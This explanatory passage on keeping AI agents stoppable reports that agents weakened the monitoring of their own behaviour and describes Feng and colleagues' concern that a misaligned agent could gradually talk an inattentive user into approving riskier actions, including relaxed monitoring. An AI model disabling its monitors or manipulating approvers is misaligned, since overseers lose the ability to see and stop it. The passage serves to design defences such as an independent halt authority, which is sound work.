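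ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour, so nobody can assume that an agent will leave its supervision intact. Even if the stop button still works, a supervisor who sees no sign of trouble has no reason to press it. A screen that shows no problems could mean that the agent is behaving well or that the monitoring has stopped working.

An agent should therefore have no control over the means of stopping it. Ghanem calls for a halt authority that doesn't depend on the AI models it may have to stop. A separate, simple program could trigger the halt, but a person would have to choose its thresholds and take responsibility for them. At every level of autonomy, he also reserves some decisions for people, including whether to disable a safeguard or change the limits on what an agent may do alone.

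Human approval protects those limits only if the person reads the request. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with the wrong goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A user could easily approve a request to relax the monitoring without reading it if it came after dozens of others in the same format. It would be safer to send such requests to someone else who is rarely asked to approve anything.
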